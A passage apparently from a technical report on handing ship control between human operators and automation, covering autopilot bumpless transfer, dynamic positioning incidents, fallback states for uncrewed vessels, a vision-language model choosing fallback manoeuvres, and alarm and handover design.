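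The NTSB inferred that the captain of *Crown Princess* left the bridge while the heading was swinging, believing either that the system would steady it or that the second officer would deal with it. Two minutes later, the second officer treated the same swings as an emergency. The captain seems to have underestimated *p*. The second officer was right to doubt the trackpilot but, judging by his first wheel order, badly overestimated how much his own steering would help.

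In the Norwegian experiment, the navigators rated the system's trustworthiness on a line from very bad to very good, and their ratings averaged 58%. Their ratings of how comfortable they would be relying on it for critical decisions averaged 44%. These ratings suggest moderate trust in a system whose plans were poor half the time, though they are not estimates of *p*. Even with an accurate overall impression of the system, the navigators could not have known from that alone which four plans to reject. Those who felt they understood the system's reasoning did not make better decisions than the others, so an operator's confidence is weak evidence that an intervention is right.

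All seven navigators wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how the planned manoeuvre would turn out. Four asked which collision rule the system was applying, and three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) tested displays that add such information in layers. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen, but the extra information did not improve every level of situation awareness. The study also found a tendency towards passive decisions.

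*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) takes another approach, contrastive explanation, in which the chart compares the planned manoeuvre with alternatives. This could help an operator understand why the ship is about to turn to port instead of starboard. It could also make a poor plan look convincing, so that the operator fails to intervene when a plainer display would have prompted them to. To test for both effects, researchers need to include scenarios in which the automation is wrong and count missed and needless interventions separately.

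## Handing control back to the automation

After dealing with a problem, an operator usually wants to hand steering back to the automation. This should be the easiest transfer to do well, because the operator is already at the controls, knows the traffic and can choose when to hand over. The main danger is that the automation resumes with information from before the intervention, such as an old heading, route or estimate of the current.

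### What has to be true first

The ship has to be back in the part of its operational envelope where the automation may have control, which Rødseth and Wennersberg call the constrained autonomy domain. Suppose an operator has just steered clear of one ship, and another will need the operator's attention in four minutes (T_DL). The automation could steer until then, but if the operator would need five minutes to return to the controls (T_MR), the operator has to stay there.

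The sensors have to agree before the operator engages the automation, but sensors of the same type can be wrong together. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body for offshore contractors, publishes anonymised accounts of dynamic positioning incidents. Its *DP Event Bulletin 04/23* (2023) describes a diving vessel with two satellite receivers and two acoustic sensors, all with equal weight in the calculation of its position. The positions from both acoustic sensors began to drift away from the satellite positions, and the operator took one satellite receiver out of the calculation to recalibrate it. If the remaining three sensors kept equal weights, the acoustic pair's share rose from half to two-thirds. The vessel followed the acoustic sensors off position. The incident did not involve handing back control, but an operator who only counts how many sensors agree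 before engaging the automation could make the same mistake.

Sensors also have to work where the ship is going. The Marine Safety Forum's *Safety Alert 24.06* describes a vessel whose satellite signal became unstable beside an offshore installation. The signal steadied after the vessel moved clear, so the crew brought the vessel back in. Near the installation, the system lost position data from both the satellites and a radar-based sensor.

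The route and settings have to be current when the automation takes over again. After an hour of manual steering, a ship may have passed a waypoint that the track controller still lists as the next one. When the controller is engaged, it could turn the ship round to reach that waypoint. If the operator skips the waypoint, the straight line to the following one may cross a shoal that the planned route avoided. Some settings can also revert without the operator noticing. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/21* (2021) warns of a system in which operators can correct the recorded locations of the position sensors on the vessel, but the old values return when the controllers reset.

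Finally, the automation's target must match what the operator is trying to do. IMCA's *Vessel rotation leads to loss of position* (2019) describes a vessel near a wind farm mast in a 2.6-knot current. The vessel could not hold position broadside to such a current, so the crew planned to turn it by joystick and let it drift. The operator switched off automatic heading control but left automatic control of forward and sideways movement on. The system kept applying thrust to hold the old position, the load on the thrusters rose, and the vessel lost half its thrust. The master had to steer clear with the remaining thrusters. Here the operator had only partly taken over, but re-engaging the automation halfway through such a turn would create the same conflict.

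### Why the rudder can jump

According to *PID Control*, a set of course notes on ship autopilots, most of them use a simple control law with fixed settings. The full version, which Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, give in general form, adds three terms. For a ship's heading it can be written as

δ = *K*ₚ*e* + *I* − *K*_d*r*

Here δ is the rudder order in degrees, *e* is the set heading minus the actual heading, and *r* is the rate of turn in degrees per second. Starboard is positive. The first term turns the ship towards the set heading, and the last term eases the rudder as the ship swings, which limits overshoot. The accumulated term, *I*, is the sum of past heading errors over time multiplied by a constant, *K*ᵢ.

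The accumulated term counteracts steady forces. *Enhanced performance bias integrator for marine automatic pilot system*, a patent, explains that wind, waves or an asymmetrical hull or cargo can make a ship need some rudder to go straight. If the wind requires 4 degrees of starboard rudder and *K*ₚ is 1, a ship without an accumulated term would settle 4 degrees off its set heading, because only an error of that size would produce the necessary rudder.

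While a person steers, the accumulated term may be zero or still have its value from an earlier part of the voyage. When the controller engages, the rudder moves to whatever angle the formula gives. To avoid a jump, the first automatic order has to equal the operator's last rudder angle, δ₀. With *e*₀ and *r*₀ as the heading error and rate of turn at that moment,

δ₀ = *K*ₚ*e*₀ + *I*₀ − *K*_d*r*₀

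and the accumulated term therefore has to start at

*I*₀ = δ₀ − *K*ₚ*e*₀ + *K*_d*r*₀

Engineers call this bumpless transfer. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* demonstrates the method on a heater. The controller runs in the background during manual control and keeps recalculating this value. In *Automatic Dock-to-Dock Control System for Surface Vessels using Bumpless Transfer*, Walmsness, Helgesen and colleagues (2023) apply the same calculation to a passenger ferry that uses different controllers for docking and for the crossing. Their method worked in several dock-to-dock simulations.

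For example, let *K*ₚ be 1 and *K*_d be 10 seconds. The operator is holding 4 degrees of starboard rudder against the wind. The ship is heading 088 degrees, the set heading is 090 degrees, and the bow is swinging to starboard at 0.1 degrees per second. The heading error contributes 2 degrees, and the rate of turn contributes −1 degree.

| Accumulated term at engagement | Rudder order | Jump |
|---|---|---|
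| 0°, after someone has cleared it | 1° starboard | 3° to port |
| −5°, left over from a leg with the wind on the other side | 4° port | 8° to port |
| 3°, from the formula | 4° starboard | None |

A jump of 8 degrees is small, but its after-effects can last for minutes. If *K*ᵢ is 0.01 per second, an error of 1 degree takes 100 seconds to change the accumulated term by 1 degree. To get from −5 to the 4 degrees that the wind requires, the ship might have to be 3 degrees off its heading for five minutes. At 10 knots, that would carry it about 80 metres to one side. Older autopilots could be slower still. According to *Enhanced performance bias integrator for marine automatic pilot system*, they typically waited 120 seconds after a manoeuvre before restarting the accumulated term.

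### Engaging in the middle of a turn

The formula prevents a jump in the rudder angle, but the ship can still turn the wrong way. Suppose the operator is turning to starboard around another vessel and engages the autopilot with the set heading still at 090. The ship is heading 110 with 15 degrees of starboard rudder and is turning at 0.5 degrees per second. The formula gives an accumulated term of 15 + 20 + 5 = 40 degrees. The rudder stays at 15 degrees at first, but the accumulated term is far more than the 4 degrees needed to correct for the wind, so the ship continues to turn away from its set heading until the excess runs down. If the accumulated term were 4 degrees, the autopilot would order 21 degrees of port rudder and turn the ship back towards the vessel it was avoiding.

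*PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* also requires the set value to follow the actual value until engagement, as when a car's cruise control adopts the current speed, and the system to be close to a steady state. In the example, changing the set heading to 110 reduces the accumulated term to 20 degrees, which is still 16 degrees too high. The formula gives the correct 4 degrees once the ship is running straight, so the operator should finish the turn and steady the ship before engaging the autopilot.

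A ship also needs room to settle after a switch of control. In *Experimental Low-speed Positioning System with VecTwin Rudder for Automatic Docking (Berthing)* (2022), a model about 3 metres long strayed from its path as it slowed and switched to its docking controller. For the next trial, the researchers moved the switching point farther from the dock. The model still overshot by 1.15 metres, or two-fifths of its length, before reversing into position. Both controllers were automatic, but a person who hands back control close to a quay would leave the automation just as little room.

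### Estimating the wind and current

Dynamic positioning can use the same three terms to correct errors in position, as SINTEF's *Dynamic positioning* explains. It also relies on a mathematical model of the vessel. Sensors measure the wind, but the system has to infer the force of the current by comparing the vessel's actual movement with the movement the model predicts. This takes time, because a single wave or a poor position reading can look like a change in the current.

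*Observer Based Path Following for Underactuated Marine Vessels* (2018) proves that, for one such method and a constant current, the error in the estimate shrinks exponentially:

error after time *t* = starting error × e^(−*t*/τ)

If the time constant τ were five minutes, 37% of the error would remain after five minutes, 14% after ten and 5% after 15. An estimate that started off by 2 knots would still be off by more than a quarter of a knot after ten minutes. A real current also changes, so the error may never vanish.

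A post in the forum thread *Mathematical model* describes a common practice of waiting about 30 minutes outside the 500-metre safety zone so that the model can build up. This is one seafarer's account, and the right time must depend on the system and the weather. In IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/21* (2021), a vessel that changed heading in a current drifted 42 metres off position and took 20 minutes to settle. Its bow thrusters had reached full power, so lack of thrust probably explains much of the delay. IMCA advises operators in such conditions to change heading or position in small steps and let the model stabilise after each one.

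An accident off Newfoundland shows how hard it is to prove that a poor estimate was to blame. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) reports in *Marine Investigation Report M11N0047* that the supply vessel *Maersk Detector* switched from joystick to automatic positioning 100 metres from a drilling rig at about 13:00 on 24 November 2011. The vessel hit the rig two and a half hours later, so the switch was probably not the cause. But the master had changed the heading by 20 degrees about six minutes before the collision, and the TSB thought the model might still have been adjusting to the waves.

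The main propellers were using less than 5% of their maximum thrust, so the vessel had plenty of power to move away. The TSB also considered the master's own position commands, large swells, a brief dip in thrust and less accurate position sensors, but could not determine how much each contributed. The system's data logger might have helped, but it had not restarted after a software reboot four months earlier.

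IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02/22* (2022) describes a successful return to automatic control. After a change of units in the settings, two stern thrusters began to work against each other and the vessel lost position. The operator took over sideways movement with the joystick and waited until the vessel was stable before re-engaging automatic control.

### *SBS Typhoon* at the quay

Waiting would not have prevented the accident on the supply vessel *SBS Typhoon*. On 26 February 2011, the vessel was alongside in Aberdeen while a technician tested a new dynamic positioning system. MAIB's *SBS Typhoon* (2011) reports that at 15:24 the chief officer turned the selector from manual to dynamic positioning, and both propellers immediately went to full ahead. By 15:24:12, the vessel had run along the quay and hit another ship.

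The propeller controllers required a signal between −10 and +10 volts, but the new system was set to send a current of 4 to 20 milliamps. It was commanding 12 milliamps, the middle of its range, which would normally mean no thrust. This reached the propeller controllers as 13.5 volts, more than full ahead. Bumpless transfer could not have prevented this, because a correctly calculated command can still be sent as the wrong signal. The error had gone undetected in a factory test, and the technician did not compare the setting with the specification. The MAIB noted that he could have simulated the signals and tested the system before connecting it to turning machinery.

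The chief officer reportedly turned the selector back to manual and set the levers to astern, but the vessel kept moving ahead. He pressed both emergency stops, but only the starboard one worked. About 37 seconds later he disconnected the port propeller, and the vessel hit a second ship before it stopped. The MAIB found no defect in the selector and concluded that he had not moved it out of the dynamic positioning setting. The switch positions did not line up properly with their labels. Moving the selector to manual would have set the thrust to zero before he touched the levers.

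### How operators re-engage badly

Operators have the most reason to hand back control when they are busiest, which is often when the automation is least able to handle the situation. The captain of *Big Orange XVIII* handed back control to take a telephone call and then forgot that the automation was in control.

An operator may also let go of the controls before the automation has taken over. If a failed sensor prevents it from engaging, for instance, nobody is steering. A lit button may confirm only that the system received the request. The mode display and the rudder's movement show whether the automation is steering, but crews can miss the display. In October 2026, IMCA reported that the master of a vessel leaving a wind farm had noticed that it was in backup mode and had to ask the others on the bridge about it.

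Looking away in the minutes after a hand-back is risky, because a wrong route or a poor estimate of the current may take that long to show. The operator also has to know how much the automation has taken over. IMCA's *Vessel collided with platform* describes a vessel in joystick mode with automatic heading, which does not hold the vessel in place. The vessel was pointing directly at a platform, the officer on watch was doing other work, and nobody had set the radar or chart alarms.

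### Whether hand-back incidents are rarer

IMCA's reports give some support to Porathe and colleagues' (2018) view that hand-back incidents are probably less common than the other types. IMCA's *Auto/manual* (2025) notes that many event reports concern equipment that people have switched to local or manual control. In IMCA's *Switching to manual mode caused loss of position* (2018), a supply vessel's thruster orders went to zero when it left automatic positioning, and the vessel touched a platform. In IMCA's *Switching from auto DP to IJS mode caused loss of control*, the same thing happened to a vessel 120 metres from a wind turbine in 28 knots of wind, and it hit the turbine. The Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA (2021) wrote that accidental deactivation of dynamic positioning was reportedly becoming less frequent, though one case had endangered divers.

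None of these sources compares the two directions of transfer. IMCA publishes incidents that companies choose to report, and does not say how many transfers took place without trouble. Most takeovers and handovers are eventually followed by a hand-back, so transfers in each direction should be about equally common. If hand-back incidents are rarer, each hand-back must be safer on average, which is plausible because the operator can usually choose a calm moment.

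However, a hand-back can cause an accident that investigators attribute to something else. The crews of *Crown Princess*, *Manawanui* and *Big Orange XVIII* all engaged an autopilot less than half an hour before they got into trouble, and the settings on *Crown Princess* were unsuitable. Three accidents are not enough to establish a rate, but counting accidents by their final error would miss the hand-back in all three.

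The 2018 estimate is probably right for incidents in which the switch to automatic control causes immediate harm, as on *SBS Typhoon*. Nobody has the data to test it for delayed effects. Shipping companies could collect this data by logging every change of mode, then compare how often trouble follows within, say, half an hour of a transfer in each direction.

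## Fallback states when nobody can take control in time

An operator may be ill, busy with another ship or disconnected when the automation can no longer control the ship safely. The ship then has to enter a fallback state. A driverless car can often pull over and wait, but a ship that stops its engine still drifts with the wind and current, and other vessels may not keep clear of it.

### Why a stopped ship can still be in danger

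In a fairway, a stopped ship can block vessels that are too deep to leave the channel. Near land, it may drift aground. A ship drifting at 1.5 knots would reach a shore two nautical miles away in 80 minutes, but a bank 300 metres away in less than seven. In a storm, a ship may not have enough thrust to hold position, because the force of the wind grows with the square of the wind speed. Thrusters that can only just hold a ship in a 30-knot wind would have to push more than twice as hard at 45 knots.

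A stopped vessel can also be in another's path. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course afterwards.

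The collision is well established because Reuters checked the video with two sources and matched the landscape and the boat's markings. The cause is less certain. An anonymous source blamed software failures and human error, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The first boat had broken down rather than entered a designed fallback state, but a boat that had stopped there on purpose would have been just as exposed unless the other boat had received a warning.

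### The least risk or a tolerable risk

Car engineers call the state that a vehicle enters when nobody can take control in time a minimal risk condition. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this is the state with the least risk in the current situation and is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites Stolte and colleagues for the same distinction, that the risk may still be above the accepted threshold.

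ISO's rule for ships excludes only intolerable risk. Rødseth and Wennersberg explain that the risk may range from negligible to merely as low as reasonably practicable.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose that over the next hour a ship has a 3% chance of a serious accident if it holds position, 5% if it anchors and 2% if it follows a slow track, and that any risk above 1% is intolerable. The slow track is the minimal risk condition, but none of the three options is a fallback state under the ISO definition. If the three risks were a tenth as large, all three options would qualify, and the designers could choose the simplest.

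The ISO rule is more useful before a voyage, because it can show that a ship should not sail a stretch of water without an operator ready to act. Once the ship is in trouble, the car rule is more useful, because one option always has the least risk. A study published by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes the minimum risk condition as a "safe(r) state", which is an accurate description of what a ship can usually reach.

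Car standards also differ on who brings the vehicle to this condition. One assigns the task to the user or the automated driving system, another only to the automated system, and a third leaves it unspecified. One research design uses a separate system, which seems sensible for ships too, since a failure of the main automation may be what triggers the fallback.

The European rules for fully automated vehicles allow a car to leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. This rule would not always work at sea. A ship that anchored because its radar failed might have to move before anyone had repaired the radar, if the wind rose and its anchor began to drag.

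### Slowing down, holding position, anchoring or following a safe track

| Option | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Working steering and clear water ahead | Wind or current overpowers the rudder, or the ship is still heading for danger |
| Hold position | Thrusters, power and a reliable position | The weather is too strong, the position is wrong, or another vessel does not keep clear |
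| Anchor | Shallow water, a seabed that grips, and low speed | The water is too deep, cables lie on the seabed, or the anchor drags |
| Follow a safe track | Propulsion, steering and a reliable position | Other vessels cross the track, or the ship is not where the automation places it |

Slowing down is often a good first step because it gives the operator more time and keeps the other options available, but it also weakens the ship's steering. The force on a rudder is roughly proportional to the square of the speed of the water flowing past it, so at half speed the ship may have only a quarter of its steering force.

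Holding position can fail even when the equipment works. On Lake Erie in August 2024, a motorboat ran into a 4.8-metre uncrewed research vessel belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, Schuler (2026) reports that the vessel was in a mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted outside a radius of about 46 metres. The vessel could not assess traffic or avoid a collision, and the pilot ashore was monitoring it only passively.

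Only about 30 centimetres of the research vessel's hull showed above the water, and the NTSB thought that the radar on local pleasure boats was unlikely to detect it. The motorboat's driver also had his radar mast folded down and was not monitoring the radio or a chart plotter, according to Swanson (2026) in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*. The research vessel was collecting water samples, so holding position was part of its normal work. A cargo ship that held position as a fallback would be much easier to see, but it too would depend on other people keeping a lookout.

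Once its anchor is holding, a ship needs no power or shore link to stay in place, but it cannot quickly move out of another ship's way. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast at about 16 knots. Both ships had crews on board, but gCaptain reports that neither had a dedicated lookout on the bridge and that visibility ranged from 0.25 to 2 nautical miles. At 16 knots, *Solong* would have covered two miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in less than one. Even an alert crew would have had little time to raise the anchor and move the tanker.

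A safe track takes the ship to a better place, such as a charted waiting area outside the fairway. It is the most demanding option because almost everything on board has to work. If the ship's position data is wrong, as the *Royal Majesty*'s was, following the track could put it aground.

Designers therefore need a second fallback for when the first one fails, and the order of fallbacks should change along the route. A ferry might hold position in mid-harbour, then anchor if its thrusters failed. A ship in deep water cannot anchor, so it may need a backup engine. Park and Kim's scenarios for a ship whose backup propulsion does not start include drifting into heavy traffic or shallow water.

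### What should trigger a fallback

The IMO's MASS Code has a section on fallback states. In practice, the automation has to detect from particular events that the ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope.

If a sensor fails and a backup takes over, the ship can continue in a degraded state, which gives the operator time to respond. If the backup fails too, the ship may have to enter a fallback state. Losing both is more likely when the same cause can disable the sensor and its backup. The failure can also rule out some fallback states. Without a reliable position, for instance, the ship cannot hold position or follow a track with confidence.

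An unanswered alert is simpler to detect, because the automation only has to run a timer. A lost communication link is harder to judge, because the ship may be working normally even though an operator ashore cannot take control until the link returns. T_MR then has no upper limit, so no finite T_DL can satisfy the condition for a safe handover unless somebody on board can take over.

The automation still should not stop the ship at every brief interruption. At 10 knots a ship travels about 310 metres in a minute, which may not matter on the open sea but could be too far in a harbour. The permitted length of an interruption should therefore depend on where the ship is. During the interruption, the automation must not simply keep following its last order. Park and Kim include a ship that keeps carrying out the last commands it received, and if one of those was a turn, the ship could circle.

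Such failures can affect a whole fleet. In August 2025 a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels bobbing off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link (2026), which cites internal Navy documents reviewed by Reuters. A second link through a different network would guard against this. EMSA's risk control measures also include the ability of a fleet to enter minimum risk conditions. Designers would have to check that ships that lose contact at the same time do not all head for the same waiting area.

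Weather can also take a ship out of its operating envelope, usually with some warning, which people may ignore. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that stayed at sea under commercial pressure, although its marine team was worried about the forecast. It capsized in busy waters on the way back to port. An automatic trigger could have sent the vessel home earlier, but only if the company had been unable to postpone the return for the same commercial reasons.

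### When the operator is halfway through taking control

The timer for an unanswered alert has to allow for the time that the fallback itself takes. If *W* is how long the automation waits after the alert, then

T_MR ≤ *W* ≤ time until the danger − time to complete the fallback

Suppose a ship will be in danger 15 minutes after the alert and needs six minutes to slow down and reach a safe place, so the automation can wait nine minutes at most. If the slowest operator takes five minutes, any value of *W* between five and nine minutes will work. If the slowest operator takes 12 minutes, no value will work, and the designers have to make the alert sound earlier.

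When an operator cannot take control in time, the fallback will sometimes start while they are still working out what to do. For example, an operator might reach the controls after seven minutes and plan to steer through a gap between two ships. If the fallback begins to slow the ship at nine minutes, the ship will reach the gap later, when the gap may have closed, and its rudder will be less effective. The operator then has to start again, and might mistake the loss of speed for an engine fault.

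Waiting longer is no better if the operator turns out to have no plan. If the automation waits until the 12th minute, only three minutes remain for a fallback that takes six.

A fallback in stages is more promising than a button that acknowledges the alert and extends the timer, because pressing the button proves only that somebody is there. The automation could reduce speed soon after the alert, before the operator has made a plan, and show a countdown to the next step. The operator would then plan for the lower speed from the start, and could cancel the next step once in control.

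Christensen and colleagues avoid much of the waiting. On their small research vessel, the automation begins a cautious manoeuvre as soon as it has chosen one after the alert, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time. The two commands blend during the transfer:

force on the vessel = (1 − α) × automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

As α rises from 0 to 1, control passes to the operator. If the signal drops out during the transfer, the vessel returns to automatic control, so it never depends on an operator who is no longer connected.

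The formula gives the operator some influence at once, but not always enough to override the automation. Suppose the automation pushes to port and the operator pushes equally hard to starboard. At the start, the automation has its full force and the operator only half, so the vessel still moves to port. The two forces balance when α reaches one third. This hardly matters if the change takes a second or two. If it takes much longer, the operator may think the joystick has failed, as the crews of *Manawanui* and *Big Orange XVIII* thought their thrusters had.

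### Letting a vision-language model choose the manoeuvre

In a December 2025 study, Christensen and colleagues had a vision-language model choose this fallback manoeuvre. They rejected a rule of always stopping, because stopping is not always possible and can increase risk.

The model receives one image from a forward-facing camera. Another program has already separated the water from everything else in the image and drawn up to 15 straight, numbered paths that avoid obstacles. The model describes the hazard in a few words and picks a path, or zero to hold position. The vessel also holds position if the model gives no valid answer. If the model picks a path, the vessel follows it at one knot, and the choice stays fixed until the operator takes over or the alert ends.

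The 40 test scenes came from a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a flag that warns of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". The researchers added the fires and signs to real photographs with an image generator. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of its raters accepted it, and up to three options could count as best.

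| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose one of the best | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

Holding position was acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes, which supports the case against always stopping. The best model did better than the simple rules, but in 13 of the 40 scenes it still chose an option that too few people accepted. Its margin is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its 68% score runs from 52 to 80% and overlaps the interval for always steering to starboard, which runs from 35 to 65%. Luck probably contributed to the model's score, since the researchers picked it as the best of about 20 model settings on the same scenes.

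The models described scenes better than they chose paths. They also missed small cues and often mistook a diver's flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. They recognised fires more easily. In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the best model's choices left the vessel 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The model's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther away.

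The sea trial consisted of five runs past a diver's flag. A person triggered each alert, the model took about 30 seconds to choose, and the operator then took control from ashore and brought the vessel to a dock. The trial showed that the whole sequence can run on a real vessel, but it did not show that the system would detect the flag by itself.

The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably recognise more of the hazards. Better models would not remove the other limits. The best escape route may lie behind the camera, and the method assumes that the vessel starts from rest. A ship at 12 knots would travel 185 metres during a 30-second wait for an answer, so it would need a simpler fallback in the meantime, such as slowing down.

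### A river ferry without its shore link

Holding position or anchoring is only a temporary measure, and someone eventually has to reach the ship. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a rehearsal of this with the *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers in central Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator on board. For the exercise, the researchers covered its bridge windows and had the operator work from screens, as if ashore. Three firefighters took part, and three researchers played the passengers.

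First a dummy fell overboard. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry about 50 metres from the rescue area until the fire brigade had recovered the dummy. A simulated battery fire followed, and the operator guided the remaining passengers onto a rescue boat. Finally the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards a nearby object. He anchored the ferry remotely, and the fire brigade towed it and tried to steer it to a dock.

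The order of events shows that a fallback can stop working during an emergency. Holding position was the right choice while someone was in the water, but it needs thrusters, power and a working control system, and a battery fire could disable all three. The anchor was the next option, but the researchers assumed that the operator could still release it from ashore after losing control of the ferry. On a real ferry, that would require a separate link that survived the failure, or an anchor that the automation could drop by itself.

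The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would need about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if its crew were busy. In a current of only half a knot, an unanchored ferry would drift about 230 metres in 15 minutes and nearly 700 metres, about the length of its route, in 45.

The participants therefore wanted controls on board that work without a connection, such as a pin or lever to release the anchor and a simple panel that is the same on every autonomous ferry. Passengers must not be able to operate them by accident. One firefighter doubted that all his colleagues would be comfortable "fidgeting with a computer screen, even with instructions". The *MF Estelle* still had a complete bridge for them to use, which a ferry built to sail without a crew might not have.

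The exercise took place in light wind with little traffic, and everyone knew the scenario in advance. The operator was physically on board, so he could feel the ferry move. The exercise is better evidence of what equipment was missing than of how well people would cope in a real emergency.

It also left open who is responsible for an empty vessel. The ferry's passengers had left by the time it drifted, and the participants could not settle where rescue ends and salvage begins. According to CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, the IMO has confirmed that state-funded rescue services do not have to recover uncrewed vessels. A company that relies on anchoring or drifting as a fallback therefore has to arrange its own tug and make sure the fallback can last until the tug arrives.

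## Designing and regulating the handover

A fallback state protects the ship when nobody takes control in time, but good design should make such cases rare. The accidents and experiments suggest seven steps for a handover, each guarding against a particular failure.

| Step | What should happen | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The automation signals that it may soon need help, while it can still cope | The operator is asleep, away or busy when the problem becomes urgent |
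| Alert | A sound and a message give the reason and the time left | The operator responds too slowly or looks for the wrong fault |
| Summary display | One screen shows the ship, the traffic, the weather and the automation's plan | The operator searches through too many readings or acts without understanding |
| Acknowledgement | The operator confirms having seen the alert, or the system calls someone else | Nobody responds, and nobody notices |
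| Explicit transfer | The operator takes control with one deliberate action, and the automation steers until then | Nobody is steering, or the operator and the automation work against each other |
| Confirmation | The system shows who has control, and the operator checks it | The operator uses controls that have no effect |
| Follow-up | The operator checks that the ship responds as intended, and the system logs the transfer | A failed transfer or a poor manoeuvre goes unnoticed |

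Operators need separate controls for acknowledging an alert and for taking over from the automation. If one button both silenced the alarm and switched off the automation, a half-awake officer might press it to stop the noise and leave the ship with nobody steering. An operator may also acknowledge the alert, decide that the automation's plan is sound, and never take over.

When the automation misses a problem, the operator has to start a takeover without the first four steps. The transfer and confirmation must therefore work just as well without an alert.

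### The alarms on *Viking Sky*

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people on board. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) reconstructs the probable events from an interim accident report and other sources. Between five and nine that morning, the four diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, which cleared within seconds.

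The next alarm came at 13:37. Two generators shut down automatically at 13:45, and by 13:58 the ship had no power. It drifted for about half an hour and came within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators.

The automatic shutdown protected the engines from damage. Porathe objects that it gave the crew no say in whether to stop there, when sheltered water was only half an hour away. A better system would have offered the option "Defer engine shutdown" and kept showing the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures. The crew could then have risked the engines to save the ship. An engine that runs short of oil may fail permanently, but the people on board were in a better position to judge that risk than the engine's designers.

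The morning's alarms also show that an early warning should explain what a fault could lead to. They indicated low oil 18 times, but Porathe suspects that the engineers did not realise this could cause a sudden shutdown. A message linking the low oil to a possible blackout in the coming storm would have given the crew more than four hours to act.

### A screen for getting into the loop quickly

Porathe proposes a screen for an operator ashore who has been idle or busy with another ship. It appears with the alarm and shows only the most important information. In Porathe's example, another ship is approaching on the port bow and should give way.

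A chime sounds, and an orange border marks the message as a warning that requires no manual action. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. A short text gives the automation's analysis, in this case that the other ship must give way and Rule 17 of the collision regulations therefore requires the operator's ship to keep its course and speed. The screen also shows the weather, the visibility and the automation's predicted routes for both ships.

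The operator first receives a warning, and a red pie chart counts down to the moment when the automation will turn the ship away in a full circle to starboard. During the countdown, the operator can choose another manoeuvre with a click or, as a last resort, take manual control. If the operator does neither, the automation makes the turn. Porathe insists that the automation must never stop operating and hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

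The countdown ends at the manoeuvre rather than the collision, so the ship has time to turn. Its length should depend on what the operator is doing. Porathe suggests scheduling operators at different "readiness levels" during a shift, each with its own maximum response time (T_MR). The alarm system would use the T_MR for the current level, calling earlier when the operator was likely to need longer. This would work only if the schedule were accurate, because an operator listed as ready might have stepped away.

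Porathe describes a joystick for taking over control from the automation. Pressing a button on top suspends the automation, and the operator then twists the stick to turn the ship and tilts it to move ahead, astern or sideways. The crews of *Big Orange XVIII* and *Manawanui* moved the levers while the autopilot was still in control. That mistake would be less likely with this joystick, because the operator takes over and steers with the same hand. Porathe doubts that operators who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could steer entirely by hand, and thinks that setting a heading and speed or dragging a waypoint may be safer.

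The screen's main weakness is that the automation must identify the problem correctly before it can select the right information, which Porathe acknowledges will not always be possible. If the automation misclassifies a drifting fishing boat as a buoy, the screen will omit the most important fact. A button that brings up the raw radar and camera pictures would at least let an operator who doubts the screen check it.

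### A copy of the ship's decision system ashore

When the link to a ship breaks, the operator's radar and camera pictures go blank. Porathe has suggested running an exact copy of the ship's decision system in the remote operations centre. While the link works, the copy receives the same data as the original and should reach the same decisions. After a break, it continues from the last data it received and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. It might also receive the positions of nearby ships through coastal radio or other vessels.

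This could bridge a short interruption, but the picture soon becomes unreliable. Suppose another ship at 18 knots turns 30 degrees just after the link fails. If the copy keeps it on its old course, its position on the screen will be wrong by about 290 metres after one minute and 1,440 metres after five. The autonomous ship will detect the turn and may manoeuvre in response, so the copy can show both ships in the wrong place.

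The screen should therefore mark the picture as a simulation and show how old the last real data is. Otherwise, the operator might trust it the way the officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted their map.

A copy could also help detect computer faults while the link works. If it received the same data but chose a different manoeuvre, one of the two computers would probably have a fault. Comparing their choices would not reveal a faulty sensor, because both computers would use the same false reading.

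### What studies of transparency have found

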